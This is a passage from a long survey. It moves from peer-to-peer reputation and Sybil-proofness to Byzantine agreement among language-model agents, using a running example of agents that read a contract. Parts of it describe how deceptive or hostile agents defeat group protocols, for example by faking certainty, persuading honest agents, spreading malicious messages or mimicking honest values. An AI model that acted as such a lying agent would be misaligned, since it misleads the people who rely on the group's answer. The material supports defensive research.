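A much simpler score needs no network of ratings. If a peer has had r good outcomes and s bad ones, its beta reputation is

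(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

Jøsang and Ismail proposed the method in 2002. It assumes the peer has a fixed but unknown probability of behaving well, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. After r good and s bad outcomes, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution. The formula gives the average of that distribution, which is the estimated chance that the peer will behave well next time.

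A newcomer's beta score starts at 0.5. One good outcome raises it to 0.67 and ten raise it to 0.92, while five bad outcomes and no good ones lower it to 0.14. The score therefore separates a stranger from a known cheat, which EigenTrust's ratings do not. It also rewards volume less than EigenTrust does. Suppose B has had 60 good files and 40 fakes from one peer, and ten good files and no fakes from another. EigenTrust subtracts the fakes from the good files to get 20 and 10, so B trusts the first peer twice as much. The beta scores are 0.60 and 0.92, which favor the second peer.

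The score assumes a fixed probability, so it responds slowly when a peer changes its behaviour. After 98 good outcomes and then ten bad ones in a row, the score is still 0.90. Jøsang and Ismail addressed this by giving old outcomes less weight. If each new outcome multiplies the earlier counts by 0.9, the same ten failures bring the score down to about 0.37. But a long good record then counts for at most ten outcomes, so even a flawless peer can't score above 0.92.

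The formula also doesn't specify whose outcomes to count. A peer that uses only its own outcomes has little evidence, and one that adds other peers' reports has to decide which reports to believe.

### Credence rated the files instead

Kevin Walsh and Emin Gün Sirer took a different approach with a system called Credence. In *Experience with an Object Reputation System for Peer-to-Peer Filesharing* (2006), they argue that past dealings are not much of a guide on such networks, because peers meet briefly and rarely meet again. Credence users therefore voted on whether a file matched its description. A cryptographic signature tied each vote to its voter, and a hash of the file's contents identified the file regardless of its name.

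A plain count of the votes would have let attackers flood the system. Each user's program therefore weighted other voters by how closely their past votes had matched the user's own. For the files on which two users have both voted, let a and b be the shares that each approved, and p the share that both approved. The weight is the correlation

θ = (p − ab) / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

Suppose two users have voted on the same ten files. Each approved five, and they both approved four of the same files, so p = 0.4 and the weight is θ = (0.4 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.6. If the second user had voted at random, p would be about 0.25 and the weight about zero. If the second user had voted the opposite way every time, the weight would be −1, and Credence would count their approval of a new file as evidence that the file was fake, so consistent liars helped the people they were trying to mislead.

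Most pairs of users had few files in common, so Credence also passed trust along chains of users by multiplying the weights. If one user gives a second a weight of 0.6, and the second gives a third a weight of 0.5, the first user gives the third a weight of 0.3. Only the last link in a chain could have a negative weight, since there is no reason to believe a liar's opinion of other voters.

Credence ran on the real Gnutella network, and users downloaded the program more than 10,000 times. In a test that sent typical searches for 24 hours, it recognised 246 of the 328 decoys it encountered, or 75%. Nobody had voted on the other 82. It caught every decoy that three or more peers were offering, so the ones it missed were mostly rare. A shortage of votes limited Credence. Of the 35,690 files with any votes, 33,530 had only one, and Credence could contribute to only about half of the searches.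 This partly supports Kamvar and colleagues' objection to rating files, because a new fake starts with no votes against it.

Walsh and Sirer also found that sharing a file was a poor sign that the user thought it was genuine. Among 123 users who had shared and voted on the same file, 72% were sharing at least one file they had voted against. EigenTrust would have lowered these users' scores for sending fakes, even though their votes were useful.

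An attacker could still build up a record by voting honestly on many files and then lying about a few. Walsh and Sirer called this the strongest attack they had explored. Some users' programs would exclude the attacker, but others would keep counting its votes because the honest ones helped those users more than the lies hurt them. Credence can treat agreement as a sign of reliability because users check the files themselves. When language models make the same mistakes, their agreement may reflect only a shared error.

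### New names and many names

Members can escape a bad record by rejoining under a new name, a practice known as whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick studied this problem in 2001, using the term "cheap pseudonyms". Cheats have a reason to whitewash when a network treats newcomers well. Treating newcomers badly discourages this but also penalizes honest newcomers for what the cheats did.

Loiseau's lecture slides *Network Economics* (2016) use a simple game to show how cheats benefit from changing names. In each round, players meet in random pairs. Two honest players earn 1 each, and a cheat earns 2 from an honest partner, who loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. When names are permanent and everyone cheats known cheats, cheating earns 2 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty is then the better choice as long as players value the next round at least half as much as the present one. But a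 player who can return under a fresh name earns 2 in every round. An entry fee, which honest newcomers must also pay, can prevent this. If players value the next round almost as much as the present one, the fee only has to be a little over 1, the extra profit from cheating once.

EigenTrust starts newcomers at zero, the lowest possible score, so a cheater can't raise its score by taking a new name. In the beta system, a peer with a score of 0.14 can take a new name and return to the starting score of 0.5.

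In a Sybil attack, one party uses many names at once. Douceur's 2002 paper, which introduced the term, showed how hard such attacks are to prevent without a central authority that vouches for identities. Peers can test one another with computational puzzles, but an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest peer can solve enough of them to pass as a hundred peers. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers that mentioned the problem. About half either recommended certified identities, as Douceur had, or offered no solution.

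EigenTrust's 10% allowance for peers with no score is easy to exploit. An attacker can fill that pool with thousands of names, send one fake file from each, and then abandon the name. Honest newcomers then almost never get chosen. Kamvar and colleagues proposed making each new name take effort to create, for example by having users read distorted text that computers of the time could not. Credence required each new user to download a large file, and later to solve a cryptographic puzzle, before issuing a voting certificate.

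### Why treating everyone alike lets Sybils in

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that a large class of symmetric scoring rules cannot be Sybil-proof. A rule is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on which peers gave or received them. The basic version of EigenTrust, without pre-trusted peers, is symmetric. A rule is Sybil-proof if no peer can use extra identities to catch up with a peer that outranked it.

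To prove this, suppose a low-scoring peer L wants to match a high-scoring peer H. L creates a false copy of every peer in the network and has the copies rate one another exactly as the real peers do. L can do this alone, because no real peer has to rate a copy. The network now has two identical halves. Swapping each peer's name with its copy's leaves the pattern of ratings unchanged, so a symmetric rule must give H and its copy the same score. L controls that copy and therefore has an identity that scores as high as H.

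Loiseau's slides also give a stronger theorem, under which no symmetric rule is safe even if the attacker can add only one identity instead of copying the whole network. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) points out that this standard is strict. A rule fails if even one peer can improve its rank in just one network, though it may still keep the damage small.

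The solution is to treat some peers differently from the start. If EigenTrust names H as pre-trusted, the copied half of the network scores zero, because no real peer rates the copies and the walk never jumps to them. Traupman goes further in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, saying that a system can be Sybil-proof only if it is fully personalised, meaning that each user works out scores from their own point of view.

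A scoring system that gives up symmetry can still be cheated. In the four-peer example, A was pre-trusted, and M1 still more than doubled its score by exchanging ratings with M2, which could have been M1 under another name. This worked because the walk kept returning to M1 before jumping back to A. Hopcroft and Sheldon remove the benefit by scoring a peer on the probability that the walk reaches it at least once before the next jump. M1 then scores 0.26 whether or not it rates M2, because its own ratings affect the walk only after the walk has reached it.

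Another asymmetric rule treats each rating as the capacity of a pipe and scores each peer by the largest flow that could reach it from a trusted starting point. In the example, all flow to M1 passes through B's rating of 0.2, so neither M1 nor any identity it invents can score more than 0.2. A peer can still improve its rank by withdrawing its ratings of others. Suppose A rates M at 0.5 and X at 0.1, and M rates X at 0.5. X scores 0.6 and outranks M, which scores 0.5. If M withdraws its rating, X drops to 0.1 and ranks below M. Loiseau's slides therefore class the flow rule as Sybil-proof for scores but not for ranks. PathRank, which ranks peers by their shortest path from the starting point, is Sybil-proof for both. A peer whose shortest path runs through M already ranks below M, so M gains nothing by withdrawing its rating.

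Even these rules limit only what each identity can get. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, add up the scores of all the attacker's identities and find that the flow rule fails on this measure. A thousand identities with a score of 0.2 each may draw far more service from the network than one. Asymmetric rules also require somebody to choose the starting peers, and anyone those peers do not know, directly or through others, has no score.

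### Finding out that a file was fake

All these systems assume that a downloader can tell afterwards whether the file was genuine. EigenTrust's ratings, the beta system's counts and Credence's votes all begin with that check. It is usually easy for a song or a film, because the user can play it. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, a peer that receives a fake recognises it at once and tries another source.

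Peers that send fakes can still get good scores if downloaders miss many of the fakes. Suppose a peer sends 100 fakes and downloaders notice only 40. They record 60 good files and 40 bad ones, so the peer's EigenTrust sum is +20 and it counts as trustworthy. Its beta score is 0.60, better than a newcomer's. A peer that sends only fakes gets a positive EigenTrust rating whenever downloaders miss more than half of them.

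How a result is checked also determines how much the rater's honesty matters. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) distinguishes outcomes that a program has verified from ratings that peers report. A reported rating is only as reliable as the peer that gave it, while a verified outcome is equally good evidence whoever passes it on. File-sharing networks had only reported ratings, but each user could at least test the next file. The contract readers cannot test a reported fee as easily.

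## The case for running classical agreement rules in code around the models

Unlike reputation scores, the agreement theorems don't depend on checks made afterwards. They apply to any kind of member, as long as the honest ones follow the algorithm exactly. A short program does that every time it runs, but a language model follows an algorithm only about as reliably as it follows any other instruction. It therefore makes sense to have ordinary code run the protocol and to use the models only to supply the values that go into it.

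In the contract job, each agent would read the contract and pass the fee it finds to its own small program. The program signs the fee, sends the same message to the other six programs, ignores messages with bad signatures and accepts a fee once it has five matching votes. No model has to count votes or judge whether the group has finished. Ruan and colleagues' system, Aegean, works similarly, with quorum rules in the software around the agents.

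If the program runs where the model can't alter it, the separation also limits what an attacker can do. A hijacked model could still submit a false figure, but it could not report $3.6 million to three peers and $4.2 million to the other three. An attacker who also controls the program and its signing key can make that member behave in any way, and a group of seven can tolerate only two such members.

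The classical guarantees require only the part that executes the protocol to be deterministic. The theorems allow any starting values, so a figure from a random process is as acceptable an input as a sensor reading. This answers Chu's argument that the guarantees do not apply to language-model agents at all because they assume deterministic and verifiable behaviour, and a model's output is neither. Chu also objects that the number of compromised agents can grow during a run, as a malicious message spreads from one agent to the next. This is harder to answer, because no counting rule helps once that number exceeds f. Code can at least slow the spread by letting agents exchange only a figure in a fixed format, with no free text to carry the attack.

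### Agents that ran the procedure themselves

Berdoz and colleagues left the whole procedure to the models in an experiment where agents had to agree on one of their random starting numbers. In every round, each agent proposed a whole number between 0 and 50, gave a short public reason, read the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended once two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, and it counted as a failure if they hadn't done so after 50 rounds. Only 41.6% of runs without a hostile agent succeeded.

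A few lines of code would solve this task when no agent is faulty. Every agent announces its starting number and they all adopt the lowest, which takes one round in a group of any size. The models reached valid agreement less often as groups grew, from 46.6% of runs with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Groups running Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 75.4% of runs when told that every agent was honest. When told that some might be malicious, although none were, they succeeded in 59.1% of runs and took about twice as long. These percentages may be less precise than they look, because the paper's run counts are inconsistent. It reports 25 runs for each of the twelve settings without hostile agents, which makes 300, but gives the total as 600.

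Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones. The hostile agents could not send different messages to different agents, the tactic behind the one-third limit, but even one of them sharply reduced the success rate.

The stopping procedure probably contributed to the timeouts, which accounted for most of the failures. With four hostile agents in a group of twelve, stopping required eight votes, so if the hostile agents withheld theirs, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round. Each agent was also prompted to judge whether the "honest agents" had reached consensus, which it could not do without knowing who was honest. A quorum rule removes the need to identify the honest agents because it requires enough votes to allow for some liars.

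### A filter between the agents

Anand and Pappas moved one step of the procedure into code. Their groups had 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, and also had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent saw only the proposals from the previous round. Hostile agents were told to pull the group towards one end of the range or the other. With 15 honest agents, the 3f + 1 limit allows up to seven hostile ones, but the groups often failed with far fewer.

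In the filtered runs, code applied a trimming filter to the proposals before the models saw them. The table gives the share of runs in which all honest agents ended with the same number. Temperature controls how random a model's output is.

| Setting | No hostile agents | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5, no filter | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Temperature 0.5, f set to the true number | – | 100% | 100% |
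| Temperature 0.7, no filter | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.7, f set to the true number | – | 100% | 90% |
| Separate comparison, no filter | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Separate comparison, f set to 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row matters in practice because nobody running such a group would know exactly how many agents were hostile. A filter set too high also discards honest values, but the remaining values were close together, so the agents still agreed. Without the filter, groups with six hostile agents failed in every run, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

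Each percentage in the table comes from only ten runs, although the main comparison used 30. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 72%. The hostile agents were also easy to filter out, because they pushed towards the extremes, which the filter is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer adversary could get past the filter by proposing values inside the honest range. On a sparser network that met the theoretical condition for up to four hostile agents, unfiltered groups already did well, and the filter added little.

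The filter kept working with more than seven hostile agents. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that, beyond the limit, some hostile behaviour can defeat any given method. The hostile agents here sent the same number to everyone, while the proof for three members relies on a liar who tells the other two different things. If all honest members receive the same list, any fixed rule gives them the same result, however many entries are false, though that result could still be a liar's number.

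Only half of the classical method ran in code, because the model still chose its next number from the proposals that passed the filter. The convergence proof requires a fixed averaging rule, so it does not cover these groups, whose success is an experimental finding. In *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI*, Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas (2026) leave a similar gap. Their code chooses which agents communicate in each round, and they prove that the group will converge within a fixed budget. The proof assumes that every agent moves to a weighted average of its neighbours' views, which a model reading the neighbours' arguments may not do. Doing the averaging in code as well would close the gap, and the model would then supply only the starting value.

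### Whether better models still need the code

The models in both experiments were small, and stronger ones already do well on the simplest version of the task. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether groups of 4 to 16 agents, none of them hostile, could agree on either 0 or 1 by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded 69% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 67%.

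De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how group size affects agreement. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 under a slightly different title. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time then saw a list of everyone else's choices and chose again, with no instruction to agree. For nearly all models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

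P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

Here m is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second. The "majority force", β, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60% of the agents hold the first option, m is 0.2. With a β of 2, the next agent chooses that option with probability 0.69, and the majority tends to grow. With a β of 0.5, the probability is only 0.55, and the majority tends to shrink.

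For most models, β fell as the group grew. Full agreement is likely only while β stays above about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit on group size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size they tried. More capable models generally had higher limits.

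*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the test and found no limit for two newer models, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. GPT-4o's majority force still fell with group size, but the decline disappeared when the prompt included a ready-made count of the two options, which one line of code can supply. GPT-4o also identified the more common option reliably when that was the only question. The model can apparently count, but less dependably when it also has to make a choice.

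Agreement is harder when agents want different outcomes and see only part of the group. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, placed 36 agents in a network and gave them 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. If they all agreed, each agent earned £0.20 for its preferred colour or £0.15 for the other. Otherwise, none earned anything. Six open models reached agreement in only 165 of 2,160 games. ChatGPT 5.6-sol, a 2026 frontier model, did so in 129 of 180 games, 30 in each setting.

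| Network | Agreement with messages between neighbours | Agreement without messages |
|---|---|---|
| A few well-connected hubs | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Small world (clusters with many shortcuts) | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Nine clusters of four | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

ChatGPT 5.6-sol closely followed the majority of its neighbours, which caused the problem in the clustered network. Agents in a cluster that has settled on red see mostly red and stay there, like the two teams of four that never agreed despite having no faulty members. Code that followed the majority would also get stuck, so putting a rule in code helps only if it suits the network. If agents can exchange messages, a better rule would be for each agent to adopt and pass on the colour of the lowest-numbered agent it has heard of. In any connected network of 36 agents, everyone would have the same colour after at most 35 rounds.

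As in Berdoz and colleagues' experiment, a small change in the instructions had a large effect. Mistral Large, one of the open models, reached agreement in 28 of 30 games when it could send messages only to the whole network. When Jones and colleagues also let it write to individual neighbours, it reached agreement in 13.

None of these tests of stronger models included agents trying to prevent agreement. The closest evidence comes from *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), in which groups first settled on a shared name for something and a committed minority then pushed for another. In one run, six such agents in a group of 24 converted everyone else within 162 interactions. Two of the models switched names when the minority was 20%, five switched only at 30% or more, and two never switched. Under the classical limit, a group of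 24 can tolerate seven Byzantine members, so a protocol that treats a decision as final would have kept the original name against those six.

### Writing a protocol and acting one out

A classical rule can also go into the prompt. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with the dining philosophers, a standard problem about sharing resources. Five agents sit around a table with five forks, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If each picks up one fork and waits for the other, nobody eats. When the agents acted at the same time, the groups deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for agents choosing at random.

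Hasan and BusiReddyGari then told the Gemini agents that even-numbered agents should take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. None of the 20 runs deadlocked. A good rule in the prompt can therefore prevent many deadlocks, though this result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 16%. In a separate test, where agents discussed their plans over three rounds before acting, they did what they had announced only 76% of the time.

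Models are much better at writing protocols than these results might suggest. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent notes on 22 papers, a software framework and a proof checker. In about 24 hours, at an estimated cost of $199, it designed and implemented a new protocol for keeping copies of a database consistent. The protocol's average response time was 12% shorter than that of the fastest existing alternative when half the requests were writes, and 33% shorter when 5% were. The system also found four previously unreported flaws in published protocols.

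The new protocol tolerates only crash faults, and its proof covers data consistency but not whether requests eventually finish. People also had to check that the formal model matched the design and remove a trick that exploited how the benchmark simulated network delays. Still, a model has to write a protocol only once, and people and proof checkers can examine the result before anyone relies on it, whereas a model acting as a member of the group has to get every step right in every run. In Jones and colleagues' game, one failed attempt to agree on a colour took 1,800 model responses.

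### What agreement on a number is worth

The numbers and colours in most of these experiments had no right answer, so agreement on them is not evidence of truth. Supporters of this view can accept that, because agreement is useful even when the agreed value is wrong. Suppose one contract agent pays the supplier's invoices and another prepares the budget. If they use different fees, the accounts will not match, and someone has to find out which agent used which figure. If both use the same wrong fee, one correction fixes both. With a quorum of five and at most two faulty members, the code guarantees that no two honest members accept different fees, whatever the models write. The code also keeps a signed record of what each agent reported.

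The code cannot produce a decision when too few agents agree. If four agents report $3.6 million and three report $4.2 million, neither figure gets five votes, and the program can only report that there is no decision. This is still a loss of liveness, but it is easier to handle than a discussion that runs for 50 rounds. A full agreement protocol could force a decision, but strong unanimity does not restrict the result when the honest agents are split, so the group might even adopt a figure that only a liar had proposed.

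Code can also keep the agents from influencing one another before they vote. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can magnify the biases of individual models, create new ones or override individual preferences, depending on group size. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that individually well-aligned agents can settle into a misaligned state purely through conformity. If the program collects all seven signed figures before showing any of them, an agent that found the amendment can't drop its answer just because the others disagree.

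That does not help if five agents independently overlook the amendment, because their votes still form a quorum for the wrong fee. The other two agents may have sent the amendment's page number with their figure, but the code counts votes without checking the page.

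## The case that agents who judge content can survive more than one-third faulty

A contract reader that receives "$4.2 million, see the amendment on page 187" can open page 187 to check the figure. A classical processor can compare a value with the values other members sent, but it cannot interpret the value and so cannot tell whether it is true.

Some researchers think this difference changes how many faulty members a group can survive. A language model can often recognise a bad answer, and if the sound agents reject bad answers on their merits, it hardly matters how many others repeat them. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this case most directly in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They report that language-model agents are more sceptical of false messages than traditional agents are, and that groups of seven, for which the classical limit is two faulty members,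 still chose the right answer with six, a fault rate of 85.7%.

### How CP-WBFT chooses an answer

The CP-WBFT system weights answers by confidence, which it measures in one of two ways. The simpler way is to prompt each agent to follow its answer with a confidence score from 0 to 1. The prompt includes an explanation of the scale, which reserves scores above 0.8 for near certainty.

The alternative is a hidden-state probe, which estimates confidence from the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. The probe takes these numbers from one layer of the model, averages them over the whole answer and compresses them from about 4,096 values to 256. It then calculates

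C = σ(w·z + b),

where z is the compressed list, w and b are fitted weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Zheng and colleagues fitted the weights on answers they had already marked as right or wrong. On other answers, the probes were correct about 85% of the time for school mathematics and 93–95% for safety questions. Those rates are probably a little flattering, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same test answers.

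Once every answer has a confidence, each agent adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. The system then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

Suppose one contract reader reports the correct fee, $4.2 million, with a confidence of 0.95, and the other six report $3.6 million, each with a confidence of 0.5. If all seven can see one another's messages, the six switch to $4.2 million. Even if they did not switch, $4.2 million would win because the system compares the average confidence in each fee. If it added up the confidences instead, $3.6 million would win by 3.0 to 0.95.

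### What the six faulty agents did

The faulty agents in these tests were weaker language models. When agents stated their confidence, the six faulty agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the sound one ran on GPT-4o-mini. The hidden-state probe needs access to a model's internals, so those tests used Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters. The mathematics questions were word problems. The safety questions tested whether agents could tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill someone in a video game. The table shows how often the system chose the right answer.

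| Network, with six of seven agents faulty | Stated confidence, mathematics | Stated confidence, safety | Hidden-state probe, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents connected | 90% | 30% | 100% |
| Chain | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Star with a faulty agent at the centre | 90% | 20% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues selected because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. In the probe's runs, exactly one-seventh of the first answers were right in every network, as one would expect if the strong agent was always right and the six weak ones were always wrong. The probe therefore had to pick out the strong model's answer on questions chosen to suit that model, and it had been trained on marked answers to recognize a correct one from each model's internal states.

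In the mathematics runs with stated confidence, by contrast, 70% of the first answers in the fully connected network were already right, or about five of the seven on average. Most of the supposedly faulty agents were giving correct answers, so an ordinary majority vote might have done well too.

The perfect scores also hide disagreement among the agents. In the star with a faulty centre, the system chose the right answer every time, but only 29% of the agents held it at the end. Something with access to all seven agents' confidence levels must have made the final choice. The classical problem has no such overseer, and every honest member has to reach the same value by itself.

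### Why the theorem still holds

The one-third limit applies to members that may do anything. The weaker models in these tests followed the protocol, sent the same answer to all their neighbours and did not try to fake their confidence. Their mistakes would be epistemic faults in He and Yu's terms.

The task also differed from the classical problem, in which each member starts with a private value that the others cannot work out. Here, all seven agents received the same question, and any agent able to answer it could do so without the others. *On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) proves that when a third or more of the members may be faulty, a group can satisfy only "trivial" validity rules, meaning those for which one particular decision is acceptable whatever values the members start with. A right answer that every honest agent can work out is such a decision, and the agents could all write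 it down without exchanging messages.

Messages become useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose the agents need the smaller prime factor of 8,051 and only one of them finds it. It sends 83 to the others, who confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. No other figure will pass the test, however many liars send one. This example best supports Zheng and colleagues' view, and it does not conflict with the theorem.

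This case depends on the task having only one right answer. If the task is to name any clause that lets the client end the contract, a lying agent can send clause 12 to some agents and clause 31 to others. Both clauses may be correct answers, so checking them does not help the agents choose between them, and they again face the classical problem of agreeing on one value.

### One agent that claims to be certain

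Under CP-WBFT, agents report their own confidence, so a hostile agent can report any value. Lee and colleagues tested this with one adversary in each group of seven. The adversary sent an old answer to an unrelated question and claimed a confidence of 1.0. In a fully connected group running GPT-5 and GPT-4o, average accuracy on 30 commonsense questions fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, accuracy in groups of smaller models fell from 61.9% to zero.

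The rules of CP-WBFT explain the collapse. Agents adopt a more confident neighbour's answer without checking it, and averaging the confidence of each answer's supporters lets an answer with only one supporter win, whether that supporter is sound or lying. For example, a liar who reports an annual fee of $9 million with a confidence of 1.0 beats six honest readers who report $4.2 million at 0.95.

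Lee and colleagues attacked the version that uses stated confidence. The hidden-state probe would be harder to fool if a single operator ran all the models and read their internal states. *Silent Dissent* (2026) offers some support for reading internal states, since it found that agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise internally. But the operator needs access to every model's internals, which providers of closed models do not usually give. If the agents belong to different parties, the probe's reading arrives as a number in a message, which a liar can fake as easily as stated confidence.

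### Letting the receiver do the scoring

Lee and colleagues' own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), ignores what senders say about themselves. Each agent answers the question and uses its own model to score that answer from 0 to 1. It sends the answer, without the score, to its neighbours. In each later round it does the following:

1. It scores every answer it has received. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem independently before judging the proposed answer.
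2. It finds the answers that score lower than its own and discards the lowest of them, up to a fixed number F.
3. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, then either revises its own answer or keeps it.

Suppose F is 3 and an agent gives its own figure of $4.2 million a score of 0.9. Two neighbours also report $4.2 million. Three report $3.6 million, which the agent scores at 0.3, and one reports $9 million, which it scores at 0.05. The agent discards the three lowest-scored reports, which are the $9 million one and two of the $3.6 million ones. One wrong report remains, with a score of only 0.3. Because the agent assigns the scores itself, a lying neighbour gains nothing by claiming to be certain.

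The table shows average accuracy in fully connected groups, including the adversaries' answers. The first three groups had one adversary and the last had three.

| Questions | Strong model | Before discussion | After CP-WBFT | After SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | GPT-5 | 69% | 14% | 70% |
| Harder school mathematics | GPT-4o-mini | 53–54% | 42% | 54% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61–62% | 0% | 59% |
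| HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 6% | 53% |

SAC mostly preserved what the agents already knew. The gains were clearest for small open models on a set of 500 mathematics problems, where weak agents improved from 42% to 55% and strong agents from 68% to 72%.

In the GPT-5.6 Sol test, discussion lowered accuracy. The four honest agents answered every question correctly on their own, so a majority vote on the seven agents' first answers would have been right every time. After six rounds of SAC, the majority was right on 93% of questions. The extra rounds also cost money, since seven agents need 91 model calls per question under SAC and only seven for a simple vote.

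### What the scores can guarantee

The filter can cut an agent off from the group if the network has too few links, so Lee and colleagues require (F + 1)-robustness, a condition on the links between different parts of the network. At least one agent's answers can then reach everybody, directly or through others, even when every agent discards up to F messages. A fully connected group of seven meets the condition for F up to 3, one more than the classical limit. The condition keeps information moving, but it does not ensure that the agents agree or that their answers are right.

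Lee and colleagues also prove that the agent scores every answer that survives the filter at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. At most F of the agent's neighbours are unreliable, so at most F answers can score below all the reliable ones, and the filter removes them.

This reasoning works only if the agent doing the filtering is reliable. Suppose an agent scores its own wrong answer at 0.2, a liar's answer at 0.3 and every reliable answer at 0.9. No answer scores below its own, so it keeps them all, including the liar's.

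Even for a reliable agent, the theorem limits scores but doesn't guarantee that the accepted content is true. Suppose a liar invents a second amendment that raises the fee to $9 million, and quotes its wording. If an honest reader scores this at 0.95 and the correct reports at 0.9, the lie passes the filter, as the theorem allows. An overconfident reader can make the opposite mistake. If it never saw the real amendment, it can give $4.2 million a low score and discard the reports that would have corrected it. Lee and colleagues name this as a key way their method could fail. We can learn little about inventive liars from their experiments, because the adversary only ever sent answers to unrelated questions, which a capable model should find easy to reject.

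### When the bad answer is persuasive

A lying agent that argues for its answer is much more dangerous. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, placed one insider trained to persuade among three honest agents. Accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4% without a defence, to 32.3% with CP-WBFT, to 36.8% with SAC and to 46.1% with a trimming filter. One faulty member in four is within the classical limit, so these groups did badly at a fault rate where a protocol run in code could at least reach agreement.

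Honest majorities can be persuasive too, even when they are wrong. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a wrong majority corrected themselves 34.4% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% on GPT-5 mini and 3.6% on a weaker model. Agents that started in a correct majority nearly always stayed there. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that when agents changed their answers during a debate, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Both results are evidence against the idea that one sound agent regularly outweighs many bad ones.

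Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied a mixture of agents, which relies even more on judgement. Three models answer a question, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and a final model, the aggregator, reads the improved answers and writes the reply. On a test that compares chatbot replies with GPT-4's, the mixture raised Llama 3.1 70B's win rate from 38.1% to 49.2%. When Wolf and colleagues told one of the seven models to mislead the others, the win rate fell to 37.9%, erasing the gain. Larger aggregators wrote better replies, but the deceptive agent reduced the quality of those replies about as much.

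The damage was greater when the aggregator could not check what it read. In a reading test, the honest agents knew the correct answer and each saw part of a passage, while the aggregator saw none of it. Accuracy was 92.8% when all the agents were honest and 44.3% when one deceptive agent argued against the correct answer. When the other agents all had the whole passage and the aggregator was Llama 3.1 70B, one such agent reduced accuracy only from 97.4% to 87.8%. The aggregator still could not see the passage, but the honest agents no longer needed one another for missing parts.

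Wolf and colleagues recovered most of the loss by counting similar replies and discarding the minority. Their software converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, sorted the replies into two clusters and passed only the larger cluster to the aggregator. This brought accuracy on the reading test back to 82% and restored the full gain on the chatbot test. When they instead told the aggregator which cluster each reply belonged to and left the decision to it, accuracy was only 55%, so the aggregator used the cluster information much less effectively than the software did.

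The clustering defence works because the deceptive agent is in the minority. Like the trimming filter, it would remove the correct reports in the contract job, where most readers miss the amendment.

### Why a wrong answer is not a crash

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the company Lyzr, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) use a different argument to reach a limit higher than one-third. Their system divides a job into small tasks and gives each task to five inexpensive models. It groups answers with the same meaning and accepts the largest group if it contains at least 60% of the answers. Otherwise it asks four more models at a time, up to a total of 13. Patel and colleagues treat wrong answers as crash faults, so they say that 2f + 1 agents are enough to tolerate f faults.

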